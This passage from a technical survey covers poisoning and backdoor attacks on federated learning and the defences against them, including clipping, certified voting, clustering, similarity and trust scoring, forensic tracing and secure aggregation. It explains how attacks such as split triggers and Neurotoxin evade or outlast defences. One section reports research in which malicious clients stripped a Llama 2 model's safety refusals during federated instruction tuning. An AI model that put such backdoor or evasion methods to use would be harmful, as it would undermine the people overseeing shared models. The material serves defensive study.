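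Backdoors on rare images became less effective when honest clients held some of those images with correct labels, though they were still fairly strong when honest clients held half. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, so the two sets of results are compatible. Clipping works well against backdoors on inputs that many honest clients have. It gives much less protection when almost nobody has the inputs, although those backdoors also affect fewer people.

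The people a backdoor harms may all belong to one small group, and some defences also harm that group. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled images of Southwest planes to ten honest clients, and the Krum defence never selected any of their updates. Adding enough noise removed the backdoor, but it lowered overall accuracy, and accuracy on the Southwest planes fell the most.

In a language model, a client changes a word's embedding only if the word occurs in its data, so honest clients seldom change the embeddings of rare words. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) placed backdoors in those embeddings. Clipping slowed the backdoors down but hardly changed their final accuracy. Adding enough noise to visibly harm the main task still left backdoor accuracy at about 75%. *FTA* (2023) found that clipping undermined earlier attacks on three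 image datasets but had less effect on its own attack, which needs only a small-norm update.

Researchers still study attackers with very limited means. *DOPA* (2025) studies backdoors from a single client and tests them against clipping, noise, FLAME, and a server that trains a new model on public data to imitate the clients' models instead of averaging them. In their 2025 survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues still list backdoors among the threats to federated learning.

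### Split triggers and backdoors that last

Several malicious clients can each plant part of a backdoor. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided a trigger pattern into four pieces and gave each malicious client one piece to train on. The finished model responded more reliably to the whole pattern than to any single piece, even though no client had trained on the whole pattern. The smaller pieces also made the attack harder for distance-based and similarity-based defences to catch.

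Fifty rounds after an attack on MNIST, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for a trigger that one client had planted whole. Both attacks altered about the same total number of pixels, but the split attack used four scaled-up updates, spread over several rounds, and the ordinary attack used one. The extra updates, rather than the splitting, may explain part of the difference. *DBA-DFL* (2025) has since applied split triggers to federations without a central server, in which clients exchange models directly.

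Backdoors fade because training continues after the attacker has left. Each round of honest updates may change the parameters that the backdoor depends on, especially if they matter to the main task. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a few parameters account for most of the magnitude of honest updates. Its attack confines the backdoor to parameters that honest clients barely change, so later rounds are less likely to overwrite it.

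The table compares the lifespans of ordinary backdoors and those made with Neurotoxin on next-word prediction from Reddit posts. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack until its accuracy falls below 50%.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Trigger of a single common word | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |
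| Noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |

In every test, the server clipped updates to the tightest limit that did not slow training. Neurotoxin had the same minor effect on main-task accuracy as the ordinary backdoor. In the test with 100 clients per round, malicious clients sent 150 of the 300,000 updates, or one in 2,000.

Noise shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, a larger relative loss than the ordinary backdoor's fall from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest updates already disturb the parameters an ordinary backdoor uses, so a little extra noise makes less difference. They caution that their method prolongs a backdoor but does not help an attacker who cannot insert one. Even a short-lived backdoor can be enough, because every user receives it if the server releases the model during those rounds.

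### Guarantees for individual predictions

Clipping and noise have worked in some tests and failed in others, and the tests do not rule out a better attack. Certified defences instead come with a proof that an attack of limited size could not have changed a particular prediction.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, developed one for backdoors. In every round, the server clips the length of the whole aggregated model, not just of the updates, and adds noise before sending it out. After training, the server makes many copies of the final model, adds different noise to each and takes a majority vote:

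$$h_s(w; x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[h(W; x) = c], \qquad W \sim \mathcal{N}(w, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $h(W; x)$ is the class that a model with parameters $W$ assigns to input $x$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter. If an attack shifts the final model only a short distance, the noisy copies are distributed almost as they would be without the attack, so their votes are almost the same. A shift of length $0.1\sigma$ can change a class's share of the vote by at most 4 percentage points, so a class that leads by 60% to 30% still wins. A shift of length $\sigma$ can change it by up to 38 points, which is enough to reverse the result.

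The proof then bounds how far a given change to the training data could have moved the final model. This gives each prediction a certified radius, and if the attackers altered their training examples by less than that radius, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack. The size of a trigger is the length of the change it makes, so one that turns 25 pixels from black (0) to white (1) has a size of √25, or 5. The guarantee covers attackers who each strike once, all in the same round, by training on altered examples and scaling up the result, but not a client that sends arbitrary numbers.

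In practice the radius is often too small to be useful. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) increased CRFL's noise until the radius was as large as the trigger of an attack called F3BA. The defence then worked, but the model lost much of its accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports radii between −0.28 and 0.42 for CRFL and about 4.6 for a newer method, which was also more accurate. A radius cannot be negative, so these figures are presumably on a transformed scale. They show that the newer method's guarantee is larger, but not how large a trigger it covers.

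Another approach limits the number of malicious clients instead of the size of the trigger. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains many separate global models, each on a random subset of $k$ of the $n$ clients, and lets the models vote. A malicious client can influence only the models whose subsets include it. With $f$ malicious clients, the share of subsets that contain at least one is $1 - \binom{n-f}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. In the worst case, all of these models switch from the leading label to the runner-up, which takes votes from one and gives them to the other. The prediction is therefore safe if

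$$p_y - p_z > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-f}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

where $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the vote shares of the top two labels when all clients are honest. With 1,000 clients, subsets of ten and a vote of 80% to 10%, the prediction withstands about 40 malicious clients, whatever they send. *FLCert* (2022) tightened the bound and proved that nobody can improve it further without making assumptions about how the individual models are trained.

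This guarantee is much broader than CRFL's, but Xie and colleagues note that it requires training hundreds of federated models, each on data from only a few clients. It probably also protects rare inputs least, since models trained on different small subsets are likely to disagree about inputs that few clients have, and fewer malicious clients are needed to change a close vote.

### Weakening a language model's safety training

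Federated learning lets organisations instruction-tune a language model together without sharing their conversations. Instruction tuning turns the model into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good responses, including refusals of harmful requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) examines what happens when some clients train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. This data poisoning is targeted because the attacker wants the model to stay helpful on normal requests.

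The experiments used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and ten clients, three of them malicious. The server sampled three clients in each of 100 rounds. The starting model had only general pre-training, so it had to learn most of its refusals from the honest clients' conversations. Another language model judged whether its responses to harmful requests were safe. The table gives results from runs in which the honest clients had conversations from the LMSYS-Chat dataset. The malicious clients' examples came either from a public safety dataset or from another language model. Helpfulness is scored out of 10.

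| | Safe responses, public examples | Helpfulness | Safe responses, generated examples | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 4.19 | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0% | 4.14 | 11.4% | 4.19 |
| Attack, Krum | 27.9% | 4.16 | 16.7% | 4.14 |
| Repair with existing data | 44.2% | 4.11 | 34.3% | 4.19 |
| Repair with data from another model | 84.2% | 4.23 | 83.1% | 4.18 |
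| Repair with the model's own data | 72.9% | 3.73 | 72.7% | 3.89 |

The attack removed most of the model's safe behaviour but barely changed its helpfulness score. Of the six existing defences, Krum restored the most safe behaviour, but still very little. Ye and colleagues think the malicious updates are hard to recognise because honest and malicious clients are mostly teaching the model the same skill, answering a request directly and in detail. When they compared the updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

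The small sample also put the defences at a disadvantage. When three clients are drawn from ten, malicious clients form a majority in 18% of rounds, and no aggregation rule is reliable in those rounds. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients to tolerate even one malicious client. But Krum did no better in federations of 50 and 100 clients with the same malicious fraction, so the small number of clients is probably not the main reason it failed.

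In the proposed repair, the server fine-tunes the global model after the last round, without trying to find the malicious clients. It uses 1,000 examples, a mix of normal requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The server can take these examples from an existing dataset, have another language model write them, or have the damaged model write them itself with a reminder about safety. Examples from another model worked best and made the repaired model safer than the one trained without an attack. The existing dataset helped much less, especially when the honest clients had conversations from a different source, WildChat. In that case, the attack with public examples had lowered the share of safe responses from 43.3% to 12.3%. Repair with the existing dataset raised it only to 17.5%, while examples from another model raised it to 82.1%.

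This repair is possible because the server's operator knows which behaviour to restore. The operator can write harmful requests, test the model on them and train it to refuse. This would not work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the operator would not know which inputs to test or train on. The malicious clients in these experiments also did not try to protect their changes from later training, whereas attackers using Neurotoxin do.

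## Telling malicious updates from unusual ones

A server could avoid much of this damage by identifying and ignoring malicious clients. But it receives only the clients' updates, and an honest client with unusual data may send the same update as an attacker.

A server should accept unusual updates from honest participants and reject malicious ones, but no test of the update alone can do both when the updates are identical. For example, some people in the American South say "I might could help". When such a speaker trains a keyboard model honestly, the update raises the probability of "could" after "might". An attacker who wants the keyboard to suggest this phrase to everyone, because most users would take it for a mistake, could send exactly the same update.

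If an attacker sends one copy of a dialect speaker's update, it does no more harm than one extra speaker of the dialect would. The attacker does harm by sending many copies, for example by using fifty fake accounts to make a dialect phrase look far more common than it is. The server therefore needs to know more than the content of one update, such as who else sent it or what the same client sent before.

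The probability that the sender of an update $u$ is malicious follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\text{malicious} \mid u) = \frac{p\,P_m(u)}{p\,P_m(u) + (1-p)\,P_h(u)}$$

Here $p$ is the malicious fraction, and $P_m(u)$ and $P_h(u)$ are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest client would send $u$. Suppose 0.1% of clients are malicious and all of them send the "might could" update. If 0.2% of honest clients also send it because their users speak the dialect, a client that sends it has a 33% chance of being malicious. If only 0.01% of honest clients do, the chance is 91%. An honest client whose user speaks a rarer dialect therefore looks more suspicious for the same behavior. The server also has to guess $P_h(u)$, because it cannot see what honest users type.

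Whether to reject the update depends on how much harm each mistake does. If accepting a malicious update does harm $C_a$ and rejecting an honest one does harm $C_r$, the server should reject when the probability of malice exceeds $C_r/(C_a + C_r)$. A server that considers accepting a malicious update nine times as harmful as rejecting an honest one should reject anything above 10%. It would then reject the "might could" update even at 33%, when two out of three senders are honest.

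### Most flagged clients may be honest

Suppose 0.1% of one million devices are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious devices and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

| | Devices | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged devices, or about 9%, are malicious. For even half of the flagged devices to be malicious, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1% of honest devices. If 20% of all devices were malicious, as in many experiments, 96% of those flagged would be malicious. A detector can therefore perform very well in experiments even though most of the devices it flags in a real federation are honest.

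Losing 1% of honest updates would hardly affect the model if the rejected updates came from random users. But if all 9,990 rejected updates came from speakers of a dialect with 20,000 users, the server would exclude about half of those speakers.

A second check helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Requiring two independent flags would leave 980 attackers and about 100 honest devices flagged, so 91% of those devices would be malicious. But a dialect speaker's update is unusual for the same reason in every round, so repeating the check would flag the same honest people again.

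### Distance and clustering

Many detectors look for updates that differ from the majority. *FLAME* (2021) describes a defence against backdoors that measures the angle between every pair of clients' models. It groups models that point in similar directions and requires a group to contain more than half of the clients, so at most one group can form. The server discards every model outside this group. It then shortens updates longer than the median to the median length and adds noise to the average.

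Earlier clustering defences always formed two groups and discarded the smaller one, so they discarded honest clients when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also send random decoys that took up one group, which left the backdoored models in the other with the honest ones. FLAME avoids both problems by not fixing the number of groups. It acknowledges that the server cannot catch every backdoored model, because an attacker controls the direction and length of its update. It uses clustering to remove the models likely to do the most damage, and clipping and noise to weaken the backdoors that remain.

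FLAME still treats the majority of clients as the honest ones. If 60 honest clients have one kind of data and 40 have another, and the two groups' models point in clearly different directions, the server discards the models from the 40. Attackers can also evade FLAME by keeping their models close to the majority's, as PoisonedFL and XFED did.

In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the server has at least two clients it knows to be honest and uses them as reference points, so the method does not assume that most clients are honest.

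1. It reduces every update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most.
2. It groups updates that lie close together, using the distance between two reference clients to decide what counts as close.
3. It finds the group that contains the reference clients, or failing that the nearest group, and removes members too far from any known honest client. This stops attackers from forming a chain that starts near the honest updates and leads away from them. Updates that belong to no group stay in for now.
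4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. These act as bridges to isolated honest updates.
5. The server groups everything again, discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest group.

The image experiments used 20 clients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and includes FLGuardian, another clustering defence, for comparison.

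| Defence | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

FLGuardian did about as well as EnCAgg when few clients were malicious, so EnCAgg's main advantage is that it still works when most clients are malicious. It can exceed the usual limit of one half because the server can use the known honest clients to judge which updates to trust. The malicious clients chose in each round whether to attack, so at most 60% of clients could attack at once. On a news recommendation task with 50 clients, EnCAgg's AUC fell only from 65.2% without an attack to 62.3% when 80% of clients were malicious.

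Reducing an update to two numbers could let an attacker look honest in those two directions and deviate in the others. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attacker, giving it knowledge of the aggregation rule and the honest updates. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg kept 94.7% accuracy, while the other defences reached 70% to 76%.

The artificial bridges should help people like the dialect speaker, but removing them lowered performance on the news task by only about 0.1 points. An average score can easily miss the loss of a few unusual clients, so this result is weak evidence of whether the bridges protect them. The reference clients also have to be varied enough. If none of them speaks the dialect, its speakers may all be too far from the reference clients to count as honest.

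### Resemblance between clients

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues proposed against Sybils, treats similarity as the warning sign. Honest clients have different data, they reasoned, while Sybils share an objective. The server adds up all the updates that each client $i$ has sent so far into a history $H_i$ and finds the other client whose history points in the most similar direction. Before some rescaling, the client's weight is

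$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Two Sybils with a similarity of 0.98 would get weights of 0.02, and an honest client whose highest similarity to any other client is 0.2 would get 0.8. The server compares clients' update histories because random batches of data can make two Sybils' updates look different in a single round. It also reduces the penalty for a client that resembles a Sybil less than the Sybils resemble one another.

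FoolsGold does not require most clients to be honest. In one test it largely prevented an attack by 990 Sybils on a federation with ten honest clients. It did worst against a lone attacker, because it identifies attackers by the similarity of their updates. In a test on network traffic with one attacker, it penalised an honest client that appeared to be colluding with the attacker.

Honest clients with similar data are also at risk of being flagged as malicious. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) warns that their similar histories can increase false positives. The dialect speaker may therefore look like an outlier when nobody else in the round speaks the dialect, and like part of a coordinated attack when several others do. The paper also points to the storage and computation needed to keep the histories and compare every pair of clients. A cohort of 6,500 phones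 has about 21 million pairs.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification Under Siege*, combine both kinds of suspicion in FLARE, a defence for compressed updates. To save bandwidth, each client sends only the blocks of parameters with the largest values, along with a list of the blocks it chose. This makes attacks easier to concentrate. If $f_b$ is the malicious share of the clients that sent block $b$, and no malicious client deviates from the honest average by more than $\varepsilon$ in any block, the squared error in the global model is at most

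$$\varepsilon^2 \sum_b f_b^2$$

Suppose eight of 20 clients are malicious. If all 20 clients send a block, $f_b$ is 0.4 and its square is 0.16. If all eight attackers but only two honest clients send it, $f_b$ is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. The bound on the squared error in that block is then four times as high, although the attackers still make up 40% of the federation.

FLARE first compares the lists of blocks. The similarity of two lists is the number of blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of four blocks with two in common score 2/6, or 0.33. The server removes clients whose average similarity to the others is unusually low. For each remaining pair of clients, it then compares the directions in which they changed the parameters in the blocks they share. The server treats clients that form a dense group at this stage as colluding attackers and removes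 them. FLAME, by contrast, accepts clients that belong to a dense group.

Jin and colleagues tested FLARE with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious, on three image datasets. Each client sent half of its parameters, and the attacks began in the tenth round. FLARE kept accuracy high and stable under false labels, random noise, and reversed or scaled-up updates. Multi-Krum withstood scaling on the two easier datasets but failed badly under noise and reversed updates on CIFAR-100, the hardest. Varying the malicious share between 20% and 40% made no significant difference to FLARE.

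None of these attacks adapts to FLARE's checks, and adding variation to malicious updates has defeated other similarity detectors. The first check also removes honest clients by design. Jin and colleagues justify this by arguing that clients with very different lists make attacks harder to detect, but that is not evidence that those clients are malicious. When they made the check stricter, it excluded more honest clients and the model got worse. Detection could also become unstable when clients sent fewer parameters.

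### Agreement with trusted data

FLTrust gives each client $i$ a trust score for how well its update agrees with $\Delta_0$, the update that the server computes from its own clean data:

$$T_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$$

The server rescales all updates to the length of its own update and averages them, weighted by trust. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending a huge update, and an update that points away from the server's gets no weight.

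The score depends on what the server's data cover. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the second matters only for the dialect. The server's data affect only the first, so the server's update is (1, 0).

| Client | Update | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical honest user | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 |
| Dialect speaker | (−0.1, 1) | 0 |
| Attacker who wants to harm dialect speakers | (1, −0.5) | 0.89 |

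The attacker earns trust on the first parameter and uses that trust to change the second. Collecting dialect data would fix this example, but the server would have to know the dialect exists and obtain text from its speakers. *FedGuard* (2025) reports that defences based on similarity and on trusted data both become much less effective when clients' data differ greatly or many clients are malicious.

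### Behaviour over time

FLDetector tests a client's consistency by predicting how its gradient should respond when the global model changes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i^t = \Delta_i^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}_i^t$ is the predicted update, and $\hat{H}^t$ is an estimate from earlier rounds of how updates respond to changes in the model. The server measures how far each client's actual update is from its prediction, averages this error over several rounds and looks for a group of clients with large average errors.

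This could help the dialect speaker, whose data are unusual but consistent. It works against someone whose data suddenly change, such as a user who moves abroad and starts typing in another language. It also misses attackers who are consistently malicious, as PoisonedFL showed. The server must also see the same client repeatedly, which seldom happens in a large federation of phones.

A reputation system combines the server's past ratings of a client into one score. Suppose the server rates each update from 0 to 1 and sets a client's new reputation to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest rating. If a client with a perfect reputation starts sending updates rated 0, its reputation falls below 0.5 only after the seventh. An on-off attacker that attacks every fourth round and sends perfect updates in between keeps a reputation of around 0.75, even if the server rates every attack 0. An honest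 dialect speaker whose updates are always rated 0.4 ends up with a reputation of 0.4.

Reputation also matters when a federation pays its participants. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that badly designed rewards could punish "honest but nonconforming clients" and undervalue those with rare data. An attacker with a bad reputation can register again unless the federation checks identities.

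### What exclusion does to unusual users

Wang and colleagues showed that a defence can stop an attack but still harm honest clients. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Another client tried to plant a backdoor with mislabelled photographs of Southwest planes. The Krum defence kept the backdoor out but also rejected the honest client with the extra photographs, and the resulting model recognised WOW planes poorly. Without a defence, the model performed more evenly across clients but learned the backdoor.

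In a test with ten honest clients that held Southwest images, Multi-Krum occasionally accepted their updates, but only when several of them took part in the same round. An unusual group may therefore need enough members in a single round for Multi-Krum to accept any of their updates.

The conflict is sharper when a federation gives more influence to the clients that the model serves worst. In one such scheme, each client multiplies its update by its loss, so a badly served client sends a larger update. A filter that removes large updates then removes the clients the scheme is meant to help. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests different filters in federations with ten honest and four malicious clients per round and counts how many of each the filters reject. The table gives the range across four datasets, averaged over seven attacks.

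| Filter | Rejected among the worst-served fifth of honest updates | Rejected among malicious updates |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs, which removes large updates | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA, which checks whether an update fits a mix of categories | 0–6% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 86–99.8% |

Under the attack that was worst for honest clients, H-nobs rejected up to 92% of the honest clients in the worst-served group. BOBA rejected almost no honest clients because it rejected few clients of any kind, including attackers.

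FUSE uses 20 trusted examples of each category to calculate how training on that category would change the model. An honest client's update should be roughly a mixture of these changes in non-negative amounts. The server first rejects updates whose amounts add up to an implausibly large total, then rejects those that don't fit any such mixture. It can therefore accept a large update from a client the model serves poorly, as long as the update passes both checks.

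FUSE did much worse in one case than it did on average. On news articles, under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, it caught none of the malicious updates and rejected 68% of those from the worst-served honest clients. The server also has to decide how many updates the filter may reject. When Sun and colleagues kept this number at four but reduced the number of attackers to zero, the filter rejected honest clients' updates instead. In the worst case, the worst-served clients' retained influence fell from 84% to 61%, while accuracy stayed stable.

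FUSE's theory assumes that honest clients differ only in how much data they have from each category, and that each category looks the same for every client. A client with many 7s fits this assumption, but a client who writes 7s differently or speaks a dialect does not. Sun and colleagues also note that neither of their checks can prove an update is malicious if its mixture and size are both plausible. An attack that stayed within these limits reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

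There is less evidence of harm to real social groups. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that robust methods may filter out honest clients with rare data, particularly from minority groups. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) found signs that a backdoor defence made a model less fair, and that this effect was larger when clients' data differed more. In *FedPCA* (2025), several methods failed to consistently give high weight to clients with rare data and low weight to those with mislabelled data, though the paper's own method did.

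Privacy noise can cause similar harm, and experiments do not always separate its effect from that of the aggregation method. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of network attacks with median aggregation. Without privacy noise, the detection rate for the worst-detected type of attack was 75% of the rate for the best-detected type. With strong noise, it was 21%. Tory and colleagues hypothesize that noise makes rare honest updates overlap with malicious ones. Every run in the main comparison used the median, so the results do not show how much it contributed. The rarest type of attack also had only five examples.

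*Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model treat groups unequally while keeping its overall accuracy close to normal. Distance-based defences do not measure fairness, so they fail to distinguish these malicious updates from ordinary ones. The Fairis defence therefore weights clients by an explicit fairness score.

### Tracing an attack and removing its influence

Once someone finds a harmful output, the server can look for the clients whose updates caused it. This is easier than deciding whether an update is unusual. For example, if a keyboard starts suggesting a fraudulent web address after "my bank is", a dialect speaker's updates probably contributed little to that suggestion.

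FLForensics traces attacks in this way. During training, the server saves the global model and each client's update in selected rounds. After someone reports a misclassified input $x$, it estimates how much each client $k$ pushed the model toward the wrong answer. In simplified form, the score is

$$I_k(x) = -\sum_{t \in C} a_k^t\,\nabla\ell(w_t; x) \cdot \Delta_k^t$$

where $C$ is the set of saved rounds, $a_k^t$ is the client's weight in round $t$, and $\ell$ is the loss when the wrong answer counts as correct. A positive score means that the client's updates lowered this loss and so made the wrong answer more likely.

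An honest client can also have a high score. If a model labels a green car as a bird, honest clients with many bird photographs may have contributed by teaching it to predict "bird" more often. FLForensics therefore also computes each client's influence on an ordinary input with the same label, such as a real bird. These honest clients should influence both predictions, while the attacker's influence should be unusually high for the car. Tracing still fails for the "might could" update because the honest and malicious clients taught the model exactly the same thing.

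The records can be very large. Google's Japanese keyboard training involved about 19.5 million updates. If the model had ten million parameters at four bytes each, keeping all the updates would take 780 terabytes. Saving every fiftieth round would reduce this to under 16 terabytes, but a phone that joined two random rounds would have a 4% chance of appearing in the records. If four hospitals trained the same model for 100 rounds, their updates would fit into 16 gigabytes.

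After identifying the attackers, the server cannot just subtract their updates from the final model, because honest clients have since computed their own updates from the altered model. Suppose a parameter is at its best value of 0 when an attacker shifts it to 1. Honest clients then remove 10% of the remaining error in each of the next ten rounds, which brings the parameter down to 0.35. Subtracting the attacker's contribution of 1 would move it to −0.65, further from the best value than before.

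Retraining from scratch without the attackers removes their influence completely, but the honest clients have to repeat all their work. FedRecover reduces this work by replaying the training with stored records. It uses the same kind of prediction as FLDetector to estimate what each remaining client would have sent without the attackers' influence on the global model. Errors in these estimates accumulate, so FedRecover occasionally has clients compute real updates.

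| Approach | What the server needs | Further work for clients |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing with FLForensics | Models and individual updates from selected rounds, and a harmful output | None |
| Retraining from scratch | The identities of the attackers | All training again |
| Returning to an earlier model | Saved global models, the round when the attack began and the attackers' identities | All training since that round |
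| Replaying with FedRecover | The global model and individual updates from every round, and the attackers' identities | Occasional updates |
| Fine-tuning, as in the language-model repair by Ye and colleagues | Examples of the correct behaviour | None |

Wrongly accusing a client does more harm here than in a single round, because the server removes all of the client's past contributions to the model. If it acted on all 10,980 flags in the earlier example, it would erase the contributions of 9,990 honest users. Keeping records of individual updates also weakens privacy, because the updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them.

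## Detection when the server cannot see individual updates

Detectors such as Krum, FLAME and FoolsGold compare one client's update with another's. Secure aggregation makes this impossible because the server sees only the sum of the updates.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, hide each update behind random numbers that cancel in the sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One client adds the mask to its contribution and the other subtracts it. Client $u$ therefore sends

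$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is its contribution, $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share, and "mod $R$" means that numbers start again from 0 when they reach $R$. A real update needs a separate mask for every parameter.

The three clients from the first averaging example have 100, 300 and 600 examples and updates of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. Each client multiplies its update by its number of examples. Here $R$ is 10,000, and the masks are 7,312 for clients 1 and 2, 2,581 for clients 1 and 3, and 9,046 for clients 2 and 3.

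| Client | Contribution | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +7,312 + 2,581 | 9,933 |
| 2 | −60 | −7,312 + 9,046 | 1,674 |
| 3 | 60 | −2,581 − 9,046 | 8,433 |

The three numbers add up to 20,040, which wraps around to 40. If the clients add up their example counts in the same way, the server also learns the total of 1,000 and gets the correct average of 0.04. But it learns nothing about client 1 from the number 9,933, because any contribution could have produced it with some choice of masks.

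If client 3 loses its connection after the others have sent their numbers, its masks stay in the sum. To prepare for this, each client splits the key behind its masks into pieces and gives one to every other client. A set minimum number of pieces can rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol works even if a third of the devices drop out, and it keeps updates private from an attacker who controls a third of the devices and sees everything on the server.

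With 1,024 clients and about a million values per update, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each client shares masks with only a few others. The server's total communication then grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients rather than to the square of that number.

### Whether privacy rules out detection

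The argument that privacy and detection conflict has three steps:

1. Updates can reveal private data, so the server should not see them.
2. Most detectors need individual updates.
3. A server that uses secure aggregation therefore loses those detectors.

The first premise is sound for phones. Bonawitz and colleagues note that inspecting a user's latest update can sometimes reveal individual words the user typed. In a recommender, the list of items with gradients exposes the user's history, mixed with some randomly sampled items. The premise is weaker for a small group of hospitals that trust the server's operator. Hiding the updates is also not enough for full privacy, because their sum can encode individual data too, as *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) points out.

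Most detectors need to see individual updates, but some defences need only their sum. A server cannot compute a median from a sum, for example, because the updates 0, 0, 0 and the updates 1, 1, −2 both add up to 0 but have medians of 0 and 1. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives CRFL as an example of a defence that needs only the sum, along with a method that applies only the largest entries of the combined update and sets the rest to zero. Fine-tuning a damaged language model after training also works without individual updates. None of these methods identifies the attacker, and *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* warns that privacy protections make it harder to establish who changed what.

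Even detectors that need individual updates can sometimes be used when the server cannot see those updates. A client can prove a fact about its update without revealing the update, or the server can have the update checked inside hardware that the operator cannot look into.

Secure aggregation also gives attackers a new opportunity. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) explains that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum. If client 1 used 7,412 instead of the agreed mask, 7,312, the sum would be 140 rather than 40. A useful proof must therefore cover the masks as well as the update.

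### Proofs about hidden updates

RoFL adds zero-knowledge proofs to secure aggregation. For every value in its update, each client first sends a commitment, a number that fixes the value but conceals it. The client also proves either that every value lies within an allowed range or that the whole update is no longer than a set limit. The server discards updates with invalid proofs. Since the commitments add up to a commitment to the sum, the server can also check that the masks cancel, and it abandons the round if they do not.

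A client could cheat a proof that covers only the update's length. With $R$ = 10,000, it could send the value 100, whose square is 10,000 and wraps around to 0, so a large update would appear to have zero length. RoFL therefore also requires proof that each value is small.

The server has to choose a limit on the length of updates without seeing them. In RoFL, it can ask clients to report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Using the median reduces the effect of false reports, and Lycklama and colleagues consider the loss of privacy from reporting a length to be marginal.

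The proofs require a lot of computation. For 262,000 parameters, a strong computer took 157 seconds to prove that an update met the length limit, and a weaker one took 514 seconds. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client's proof. Both proving and checking times grow in proportion to the size of the model, so a model with ten million parameters would take the stronger computer about 100 minutes per round.

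If the server limits each value in an update instead of the update's total length, it can save time by checking a random sample of the values. It chooses the sample after the client has committed to its values, so the client cannot adjust them. If at least 0.5% of the values break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9, but an attacker who breaks the limit in only a few places will probably go undetected.

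EIFFeL supports a wider range of checks by having clients verify one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into pieces and sends one piece to every other client. The recipients check their pieces, and the server combines their results. If fewer than a third of clients are malicious, the malicious clients cannot reconstruct an honest client's update from their pieces or change the result by lying about them. The server can remove an invalid update and continue the round, so an attacker cannot stop training by repeatedly sending invalid updates.

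The check can be any calculation on one update and publicly known numbers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested limits on an update's length, its distance from an update the server had computed from public data, and its disagreement in direction. A server can therefore run a test much like FLTrust's on updates it never sees, but not Krum, which compares clients' private updates with each other. On handwritten digits, the hidden checks worked about as well as the same checks on visible updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 7% lower because the researchers had compressed updates from 273,000 values to 10,000 to make the proofs practical to compute.

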